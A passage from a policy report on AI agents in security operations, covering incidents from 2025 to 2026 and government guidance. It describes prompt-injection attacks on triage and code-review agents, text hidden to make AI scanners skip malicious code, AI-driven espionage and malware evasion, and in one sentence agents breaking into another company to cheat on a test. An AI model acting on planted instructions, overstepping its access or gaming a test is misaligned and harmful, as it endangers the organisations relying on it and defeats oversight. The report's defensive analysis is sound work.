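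The maintainers of Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take over this agent with a malicious report and, through further steps, reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later somebody published an unauthorised version, which installed another AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours before the maintainers withdrew it. The harm was small because this second agent was a legitimate product, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

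That agent triaged bug reports, and its most important similarity to a SOC's triage agent is that strangers wrote everything it read. Its job didn't require the ability to publish software, but it shared a build system with the process that did the publishing, and the attacker could move from one to the other. A security team that has carefully limited its agent's permissions should therefore also check what else runs on the same machines.

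In the same month, an automated attacker calling itself hackerbot-claw searched open-source projects for badly configured build systems. At one project, it rewrote the instructions for an AI code reviewer based on Claude to try to make it change the code. The model detected the manipulation and refused. This is a rare public example of an agent resisting a real attack. It is consistent with the experiments in which newer models resist crude injection well, but one case does not show how often agents resist real attacks.

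The same attacker was more successful against Trivy, a widely used free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. The attacker stole a credential through an ordinary mistake in the project's build system. Aqua Security replaced its credentials but didn't completely shut the intruders out, and in March attackers used the remaining access to publish malicious versions of the scanner. These stole passwords and keys from the systems they were used to check. One victim was LiteLLM, software that connects other programs to AI models, and attackers soon published malicious versions of it too.

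Trivy had the privileges that people now give to AI agents, though it isn't one itself. Companies run it automatically on every new version of their software, often on machines that hold the credentials for releasing that software, and they trust it because it is a security tool. An AI agent that scans code would have the same access and trust. Attackers could tamper with it, as they did with Trivy, and could also manipulate it through the code it reads. Resistance to prompt injection protects only against the second kind of attack, so it would not have helped Trivy's users.

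Salesloft Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that Drift held for its customers and used them to copy records from hundreds of organisations. Google's threat intelligence team put the number of potential victims at more than 700. They included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable, all of which sell security products.

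The stolen records included customers' messages to support staff, some of which contained passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. So a security company could run its SOC perfectly and still lose secrets through a sales chatbot, because the marketing department had connected the chatbot to a database that the support team also used.

The attackers also targeted Okta, which sells sign-in software, but they couldn't use its token. Okta had restricted the token to a short list of network addresses, and the attackers were connecting from an address not on it. This old control needs no AI, and it would work just as well on the credentials a company gives to a SOC agent.

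## State hackers' use of AI and attacks on it

Hacking groups that work for governments have more time and money than most criminals, and they choose targets for strategic reasons. Since late 2025, AI companies and security firms have published many accounts of these groups using AI to attack, but much less about states attacking the AI that other people rely on.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

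In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

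People chose the targets. Software the group had built divided each attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. Claude searched for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, stopping at a few points for a person's approval. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours, one operator could keep about 24 such attacks going at once.

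Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. If every action counts equally, a model that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the work, even if the choice of target mattered more than all of them. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the group would have achieved without AI.

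Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, which helped the victims. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Defenders' agents also tend to report success when they have failed.

Security researchers criticised the report for offering little that outsiders could check. It names no victims and gives no technical indicators, the traces other defenders could look for in their own logs. Most of the group's tools were standard open-source ones, which makes it harder to tell how much the AI added. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and it doesn't say whether any targets had already noticed the intrusions.

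Anthropic's account of what Claude did is still fairly credible, because the company had its model's records and little to gain from admitting that spies had fooled it. The claim that the Chinese state was responsible is harder to assess, because Anthropic published almost none of the evidence.

### What state-linked groups did in 2026

Much of the reported use is mundane. According to CyberScoop's summary of Google's findings in February, state groups treated Gemini as one tool among many. One North Korean group consulted it several days a week for technical support, and another used it to research jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes the Iranian group APT42 using AI to find email addresses and translate material for convincing local-language messages.

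OpenAI's June and October reports on state-linked activity are about propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

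Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that went much further, targeting more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

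The most worrying part for security teams is how this group responded to detection. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the software until none did. Some of the group's software also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so a new detection rule might never reach them. Attackers used to need time and skilled labour to get around each new rule. Anthropic argues that defenders may now bear more of the burden, though it doesn't report how long each rewrite took.

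Several groups linked to China or North Korea have used AI to look for software flaws. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google also described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google didn't say whether either attack succeeded.

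Anthropic found a more productive operation, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha, whose members included two undergraduates. The group's agents searched for flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away, and in one month found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) in network equipment. The group also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product of the kind organisations use to detect intrusions, and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

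Anthropic calls this espionage but names no state sponsor, and the evidence for one is mixed. The group collected foreign military documents and scouted foreign governments' networks, as an intelligence agency might. But Anthropic also writes that the operators' hands-on intrusions targeted only victims inside China. That is odd for a foreign espionage operation, and hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

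In November, Google announced what it believes is the first attack that AI carried out from start to finish with no person involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. Its victims included French media, entertainment and education websites. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July without a person directing them, so Google's claim can hold only for attacks that somebody intended.

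Google didn't name a group or a state, so this may have been ordinary crime. The system was fast but left a lot of evidence. Much of what attackers produce with AI also doesn't work. After the makers of PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most were useless and probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Defenders still have to sort the few that work from the rest.

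### Attacks on the AI that others rely on

All of these groups used AI as a tool. The best-known state-linked attack on somebody else's AI involved Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. In June 2026, attackers took over the account of a programmer who could publish Mastra's code and released versions that also installed a malicious package. The package's name imitated that of a popular programming tool.

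CrowdStrike attributes the attack to STARDUST CHOLLIMA, a group linked to North Korea. Microsoft (2026) attributes it with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, which SecurityWeek identifies as another name for the same group. The attack affected Mastra, a single AI framework that its developers distribute as many small packages. CrowdStrike's announcement refers to 131 framework packages, and Microsoft counted more than 140 affected packages. The announcement also says that the group compromised "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks", which wrongly suggests that it reached a large part of the AI industry's software.

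The attackers seem to have wanted money. SecurityWeek reports that the malicious software looked for more than 160 cryptocurrency-related browser extensions. It ran as soon as somebody installed an affected package, so it didn't have to fool an AI model. Anybody who used the Mastra framework could have been a victim, including a security company that built its triage agent with it.

The same group had probably used this method before. On 31 March, attackers used a stolen account to publish malicious versions of Axios, a library that programs use to send requests over the web. CrowdStrike attributes this attack to STARDUST CHOLLIMA with moderate confidence. Axios isn't an AI tool, so the group may have chosen Mastra because many programmers install it, not to reach AI agents in particular.

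Criminals have gone further in manipulating AI itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The criminal used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. The planted instructions were a form of indirect prompt injection, and a carelessly built SOC agent could fail in the same way.

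Another criminal group, TeamPCP, claimed responsibility for the attacks on the Trivy scanner and LiteLLM in March. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the group later hid text in the comments of its malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the dangerous part. Mitchell doesn't report whether this worked.

### Has a state manipulated a defender's agent?

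None of these state-linked cases involved manipulating an agent that a SOC used for triage or response. The closest case is the Changsha group's search for flaws in a security product. But Anthropic named no state sponsor, the flaws were in the product's software, and there was no sign that anyone manipulated an AI model. TeamPCP did attack defenders' AI, but it is a criminal group. There are three plausible reasons why no such attack has been publicly attributed to a state.

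State hackers may not have needed to attack defenders' AI agents. Anthropic found that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. An intruder who can sign in with a real employee's password may never trigger an alert for an agent to judge. Most SOCs that use AI also limit it to triage or recommendations, so an attacker who takes control of the agent often gains few powers.

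Secrecy could also hide such cases. A ministry whose AI agent ignored an intrusion would probably not announce it, and the intelligence agency that identified the culprit might classify the evidence. A state that found a reliable way to fool a popular security product would have good reason to save the method for a crisis, since using it would risk exposing it.

Poor detection is the most troubling possibility. Criminals such as TeamPCP publish their malicious code where anyone can download it, so researchers find the hidden text. If a state planted text in one ministry's private logs, it would appear only there, and the agent reading those logs might not flag it because the text had fooled it.

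The lack of a public, attributed case is weak evidence that no manipulations have succeeded. Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented rates, that victims notice 20 percent of manipulations, can link 30 percent of those to a state, and publish 20 percent of the ones they can link. Each manipulation then has a 1.2 percent chance of becoming a public, attributed case. The chance that none became public would be about 89 percent if there had been 10 manipulations and about 30 percent if there had been 100. If the real rates are anything like these, the lack of a case is strong evidence against a thousand successful manipulations but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

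So far, the main reason is probably that states don't need new methods, because the older ones still work so well. That would change if agents became the main obstacle to an intrusion.

### Who can see the attackers, and what they gain by telling

The published cases differ a lot in how firmly they identify a culprit:

| Case | Reported by | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group |
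| Theft of drone technology and government data | Anthropic | A Russian-speaking operator, consistent with reports that point to Midnight Blizzard |
| Search for flaws from Changsha | Anthropic | Chinese speakers, no state sponsor named |
| Automated attacks on French websites | Google | Russian speakers, no group or state named |
| Mastra | Microsoft | Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group (high confidence) |
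| Axios | CrowdStrike | STARDUST CHOLLIMA, another name for the same group (moderate confidence) |

The US and British governments link Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Language is much weaker evidence of who is behind an attack than a link to a known group. In the French case, Google relied on Russian comments in the attackers' code, but people speak Russian in many countries, and an attacker can ask an AI model to write comments in any language. Anthropic says investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to identify the attacker either, because one person with AI can now do what once required a state's resources.

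An AI company sees what attackers ask its models to do, but often can't see what happens on the victim's network. A security company sees its customers' machines, but may not know which model, if any, wrote the commands. Google sees some of both because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions. Cases are most convincing when several observers describe them independently. For example, Microsoft reported in July on a method of attacking hotel guests' devices, and Anthropic later found the Russian drone spies using it.

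AI companies can't see what attackers do with models run on the attackers' own machines, and the system behind the French attacks partly relied on such models. When attackers use stolen access keys, their activity appears to come from the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a large sample of the attackers it caught on its own service, but it can't show what other attackers were doing.

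These companies also have products to sell. Anthropic's 2025 report advises security teams to try AI in their SOCs. On the day Google announced the automated attack, it also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI defence product. OpenAI had a political interest in one of its cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres, which OpenAI needs, for rising electricity prices. These interests probably affect which findings the companies publicise, but they don't make the findings false.

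Companies often have good reasons to withhold details. Naming a victim can harm it, and publishing indicators lets attackers see what to change. Anthropic's September 2026 report is more open than its 2025 report, since it names malicious software and lists indicators for several cases.

The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea routinely deny sponsoring cyberattacks. A denial is weak evidence of innocence, because guilty and innocent governments alike would issue one. But when an accuser publishes no evidence, an innocent government has nothing specific to rebut, and outsiders can't judge who is right.

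Second-hand accounts can inflate counts of state attacks. In May, Google reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed AI had helped to develop, and attributed it to criminals. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes it instead to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google's report also discussed state groups' interest in finding flaws, and the summary apparently merged the two findings.

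### Would attackers slow down if defenders refused agents?

Giving up security agents would probably not reduce state hackers' AI-assisted attacks by much. The Chinese group in 2025 and the Russian drone spies got their AI from a commercial provider and used it against ordinary weaknesses, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they needed their victims to have security agents. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. One month is a small sample, and AI may not explain the whole increase, but a SOC can't reduce that number by switching off its triage agent.

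Defenders' use of agents can help attackers in two ways, though. First, every agent needs credentials, and criminals now steal keys to AI models and use them to run further attacks at the victim's expense. A security team's key would be as useful to them as anyone else's. Second, attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The Russian group already uses agents to test its malware against security products, and it could test against a triage agent in the same way.

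Attackers would make some progress even if defenders didn't adopt AI agents, while other progress depends on adoption. In an invented example, a team catches 60 percent of intrusions alone and 80 percent with an agent. Attackers then improve, so the team would catch only 40 percent alone and 65 percent with an agent that nobody manipulates. But attackers also learn to manipulate the agent in 15 percent of intrusions, which lowers the team's catch rate with the agent to about 55 percent. That rate has fallen by about 25 percentage points, of which 15 come from general progress and about 10 from attacks on the agent. It is still higher than the 40 percent the team would catch alone.

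The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the first kind of progress much better than the second. It also suggests that agents could help defenders most by working through alerts. Automated attackers currently make many mistakes and leave many traces, but this helps only a team that can get through all the resulting alerts.

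## What the evidence implies for national cyber defence policy

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) told organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In June, the heads of the same agencies urged organisations to bring AI into their security operations without delay. Security operations teams read private email, handle stolen passwords and can disconnect machines, so very little of their work is low-risk or non-sensitive. A government setting policy on AI security agents has to decide which advice applies to them.

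### The May and June advice

In the May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divided the risks of agents into five kinds and gave an invented example of each:

| Kind of risk | What it means | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
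| Design and configuration | The owner sets the agent up insecurely | A customer support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps trusting a tool that an attacker now controls |
| Behaviour | The agent does something its owner didn't intend | An agent that installs patches also deletes the firewall's logs, because somebody asked it to |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | One agent picks a malicious tool, and other agents accept the false information it returns |
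| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused the harm | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one made the mistake |

Later incidents have fit the list well. Within two months, OpenAI's agents had used a credential shared by many workloads (privilege), reached the internet through a poorly isolated service (design), broken into another company to cheat on a test (behaviour) and accepted one another's false claims of permission (structural).

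The agencies concluded that, until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggested that a company could drop some repetitive, low-value tasks instead of giving them to an agent.

The June document, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), is much more urgent. The agencies' leaders expected AI to transform attack and defence within months. They wrote that attackers already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." However, none of their five practical actions requires AI. They told organisations to expose fewer systems, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents.

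The leaders wrote about "AI tools" and never mentioned agents, so an organisation could follow both documents by using AI that only gives advice. Such AI is still vulnerable. The model in Pandey and Bhujang's log study only gave advice, and attackers still spoiled up to 96 percent of its summaries. The organisation would also lose much of the speed that the leaders want.

A security team has to weigh what can go wrong with an AI agent against the danger of going without one while attackers get faster. The May guidance covers the first risk but contains little on the second, and the June statement is about the danger of delay but contains almost nothing on how the defenders' own AI could fail.

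### Does staged autonomy reconcile them?

Australia has tried to combine the two. In separate advice for security teams, also from May, the Australian Signals Directorate said agents should act alone only when the action is "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and expand agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice to "start small", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports.

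In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The notice, which cites both of the agency's May documents, advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and tells security teams that AI can support their analysis and decisions.

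Introducing agents in stages resolves most of the conflict, because teams start with low-risk work and can move beyond it later. This also fits the evidence, because agents differ so much in skill and in resistance to manipulation that a team has to learn how its own agent behaves.

But none of this advice covers how much assurance is enough to move to the next stage. One way to decide is to use the break-even model. A team could run the agent alongside its staff for a few months without any permissions, compare what each catches, and pay somebody to attack the agent. The team would then grant a new permission only if a pessimistic estimate of the share of intrusions in which attackers manipulate the agent stayed below the threshold for that permission. In the earlier invented example, the threshold was 25 percent for an agent that only advises and 11 percent for one that can lock accounts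 and isolate machines.

The Australian rules also conflict on whether an agent may isolate a laptop on its own, which is one of the most useful things an agent can do. Isolation is narrow and easy to reverse, so an agent with prior approval may do it alone. But the same document requires a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolation changes the laptop's state.

A bigger problem is that closing an alert passes the reversibility test because anyone can reopen it, even though nobody will if they have no reason to doubt the verdict. The experiments suggest that wrong verdicts of "harmless" are among the most serious failures of triage agents, but the advice has no specific rule for them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a SOC grows confident in its platform's ability to suppress false alarms, with no mention of anyone checking the suppressed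 alerts. Official guidance should require teams to review all serious closed alerts and a random sample of the rest.

### Limits on privilege and human approval

Limits on what an agent can see and do have the best support of any policy option. The Five Eyes agencies all recommend them, and so does David C of the NCSC, who assumes that some manipulation will always succeed. Okta escaped the Salesloft Drift thefts because it had restricted where its token would work. The May guidance adds that credentials should expire when a job is done, and that agents should be barred from changing their own permissions and unable to alter logs. Protecting the logs is especially important in a SOC, because an agent that can edit them can destroy the evidence that it was manipulated.

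Limits on an agent's powers slow the response, since an agent that can't isolate a machine has to wait for somebody who can. They also do little about false verdicts, and they wouldn't have helped users of the Trivy scanner much, because the scanner often ran where it could reach valuable credentials. Governments can impose limits on their own SOCs immediately. Imposing them on private companies is harder, because a regulator can't see how each company has configured its agents.

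Human approval is the other common recommendation. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August calling for isolated test environments, human oversight and tight access controls. In the three arrangements DIGIT describes, a person can approve each action beforehand, watch and step in when necessary, or leave the agent to run without review. The NCSC also wants named people to be responsible for an agent's activity, and warns organisations not to rely on prompt instructions alone. Under the May guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

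Requiring approval for every irreversible action sounds sensible, but reversibility is a poor guide to cost. Suppose that nine in ten of an agent's "true positive" verdicts are correct, and that a person needs 30 minutes to check one and always gets it right. The costs here are invented:

| | Office laptop | Hospital records server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it by mistake | $200 | $1,000,000 |
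| Cost of a 30-minute delay in a real intrusion | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Average cost per verdict if the agent acts at once | $20 | $100,000 |
| Average cost per verdict if the agent waits | $18,000 | $45,000 |

The agent should isolate the laptop at once but ask a person before isolating the server. Both actions can be reversed, but the harm to patients may not be. A rule based on how much harm a mistaken action could do would therefore work better than one based on reversibility, and each organisation could list its critical machines in advance. Somebody would also have to be available to answer the agent at night and at weekends, as Hugging Face's responders learned in July.

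### Independent testing before purchase

Almost all the trials of security agents come from companies that sell them, so governments have good reason to test products before buying them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The National Academies want governments and companies to build shared standards and evaluation infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate warns security teams that vendors' claims and demonstrations aren't enough, and that buyers should test tools in their own environment with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

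A government could test a product once and publish the result for everybody, but a product that passes can be less secure than the result suggests. If an agent resists all of 300 independent attempts at manipulation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

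Test results also go out of date. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by an older model, but not every attack by a newer one. If a purchasing department takes a year to approve a product, the supplier may have replaced the model inside it before it is in use. Short tests that the government repeats after every change of model would be more useful than a single long one. Contracts would have to give the buyer the right to run these tests, and suppliers would probably charge for that.

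The US government plans to test models with a classified benchmark that measures how capable they are at cyber operations, to decide which ones need special handling. The benchmark isn't designed to measure how often an attacker can fool a particular product, which a SOC needs to know.

### Mandatory reporting of agent incidents

Nobody knows how often attackers manipulate defenders' agents, and the most direct way to find out is to require organisations by law to report such incidents. The Five Eyes agencies ask governments and AI developers to compile threat information together but have not called for such a law. Australia also advises buyers to agree on incident reporting with their suppliers. Voluntary reporting has produced very little about security agents, perhaps because a security operations centre has nothing to gain by admitting that its agent ignored an intruder.

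A reporting law could be limited to cases in which a security agent exceeded its permissions, caused an outage or wrongly cleared an intrusion that was discovered later. Regulators would also need to know how many organisations use agents and how many alerts those agents handle, since ten incidents among 100 SOCs would be a much higher rate than ten among 10,000.

A law requiring organisations to report manipulations of their AI agents would have drawbacks. Reports take staff time in the middle of an emergency, and a central file of successful manipulations would be valuable to attackers. Penalties could also discourage organisations from looking for manipulations they would have to report. Keeping the reports confidential and publishing only totals would avoid some of these problems. Even then, the totals would be a minimum, because they would leave out every manipulation that nobody noticed.

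### Public money for repairs

By November, open-source maintainers had yet to patch 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The NCSC has warned that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for dealing with them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

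Clearing Anthropic's backlog might be cheap. Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to review 110 AI-written patches. At that rate, reviewing one patch for each of the 4,458 flaws would take about 81 person-weeks. Real repairs are harder than reviewing patches for planted flaws, and reviewers rejected about 42 percent of those patches, so suppose the work takes ten times as long. That would be about 17 person-years, or $3.4 million at $200,000 a year for each engineer. The estimate is very rough, but a national government could afford a far higher cost.

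Finding suitable people would be harder than finding the money. Maintainers who know the code may have other jobs, and they would have to check any patch a stranger wrote. Paying maintainers for their time seems better than paying for each patch, because paying per patch could attract a flood of worthless submissions, as payments for bug reports did. Public money would also subsidise large companies that use open-source software for free. And a patch protects nobody until users install it, and installing it can cause outages.

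US policy so far offers money for finding flaws but only coordination for fixing them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told budget officials to look for grant money for developers of "advanced AI vulnerability detection". AI companies already pay for a lot of detection, so the grants would do more good if they paid for repairs.

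The order's clearinghouse is more promising. Officials had 30 days to set it up in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to stop different teams from searching for the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate the repair and distribution of patches. Confirmation alone would save maintainers many hours. But the Treasury has to consult the NSA when forming it. Because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, some software makers, especially foreign ones, may not want to give the clearinghouse details of flaws they haven't fixed.

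### Access to models as a national dependency

The June order also directed officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Ten days later, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days, until 1 July. On 22 June, while those models were unavailable, the Five Eyes leaders published their call to use AI without mentioning that defenders might lose access to a model.

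The danger for one company is that an intrusion happens during such a gap. If the gap came once a year, a randomly timed intrusion would have about a 5 percent chance of falling within it. If a country's SOCs all used the same model, they would lose it at the same time, and attackers would know because the withdrawal would be in the news.

To reduce this risk, governments can arrange vetted access, in which a provider checks defenders in advance and gives them its best models with fewer restrictions. They can also run a model on their own machines, either by training one or by paying a developer to install a closed model there. Or they can rely on foreign open-weight models.

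| | Vetted access | Government-run model | Foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off? | The provider or the provider's government | Nobody quickly, if the contract is sound | Nobody, once it is downloaded |
| Resistance to manipulation | Usually the best available | Depends on the model | Very weak in the swarm experiment |
| Where do sensitive logs go? | Usually to the provider | They stay in-house | They stay in-house, if the user runs the model |
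| Main cost | Dependence on somebody else's list | Hardware, staff and slower upgrades | Extra checking, and little knowledge of how the developer trained it |

Vetted access solves the problem Hugging Face had when commercial models refused its forensic work, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss in June, because a company's approval doesn't protect against an order from its government. Under the US framework, the government will help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. Neither the list of partners nor the thresholds that determine which models count are public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Without access to the list, a hospital in Canada or a bank in Australia can't plan around it.

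Foreign open-weight models are a reasonable fallback only for reading logs on an isolated machine, with analysts checking the findings. They are the cheapest fallback, and Hugging Face used a Chinese one successfully in July, but they barely resisted Google DeepMind's swarm.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US framework covers only closed models, so it won't improve knowledge of open ones much. The US government can still test open models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, and allied governments could share that work.

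The National Academies think that controls on leading models, exports of important hardware and the distribution of models may slow attackers and buy time for defenders. They expect such controls to be only partly effective, in part because developers in several countries release open models, and conclude that long-term security depends more on resilience than on restricting access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar prediction from history in a commentary. Automated hacking tools caused alarm in the 2000s, then became standard for both attackers and defenders. The new AI tools may likewise expose some organisations before defenders adapt.

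If restrictions can only delay attackers, it matters whether defenders can use the delay. The June withdrawal took the models away from defenders too, while Russian and Chinese groups could still use other models. A government that restricts a model in future could let vetted defenders keep using it for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while they switch to an alternative. This would leave a small risk that a vetted defender misuses the model.

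Countries that don't host a leading AI company have less control over the models their defences depend on, so a fallback matters more to them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how their defence continues when an AI tool fails. It also suggests asking vendors which outside models a product depends on, what the product does when its AI stops working, and how easily a customer could move to another supplier. Governments could ask vendors these questions about every security product they buy. They could also run a yearly exercise in which SOCs work for a day without their usual model, to give analysts some practice in skills they might otherwise lose.

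### What governments have done so far

In the US, the June order let developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order describes this access as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing system. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic ten days later might still hesitate to refuse. The White House completed its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

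The order also gave the Secretary of War 30 days to prioritise the defence of the military's computer systems. It set no limits on what agents may do there on their own.

The UK has the most ambitious plan, called Cyber Shield. It would use "red" agents to search government networks and critical infrastructure for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend them, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that some of the automated scanning already exists, but fully autonomous repair doesn't and needs more research. Cyber Shield would start by finding flaws and threats and move towards automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

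That order makes technical sense, but it risks adding to the backlog of repairs. SecurityBrief UK quotes a critic who says the NCSC's announcement "contains its own rebuttal", because the NCSC admits that many attacks succeed through outdated systems and slow patching, then proposes agents to fix these problems. The criticism is fair, because an agent can write a patch for an old hospital system in minutes, but somebody still has to agree to restart the system. Dave Chismon makes the same distinction in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), quoting a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

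The national system may also arrive too late. The director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, wants it working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. But in November the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's announcement of the system gives no timetable. The government calls the system "sovereign" but plans to build it with leading AI companies. Most of those are American, so the UK would need a fallback in case it lost access to their models.

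The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Britain's main new security law, is moving slowly. The version introduced in November 2025 would cover companies that manage other organisations' computers and require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. The King's Speech in May 2026 confirmed that the bill would carry over into the next session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

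The EU relies more on binding rules, though they fit security agents poorly. Its AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure, to resist manipulation. But the Act's introductory text excludes components meant only for cybersecurity, so many SOC agents probably escape the strictest requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires makers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, starting in September 2026. That should help with flaws in an agent's software, but it may not cover an agent that works as designed and is misled by false information planted in a log.

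Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. The government learns early what needs fixing, but it also gets a list of flaws that its hackers could use before a fix exists. The American clearinghouse will have to persuade companies that it doesn't create the same conflict.

### Organisations that can neither adopt nor abstain safely

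Most of this advice assumes that an organisation has a security team. The May guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, and about 60 of them are for organisations that deploy or operate agents. These include running several independent monitoring systems and using cryptographic checks to confirm that an agent is running unmodified code, which a town council with one IT technician won't do.

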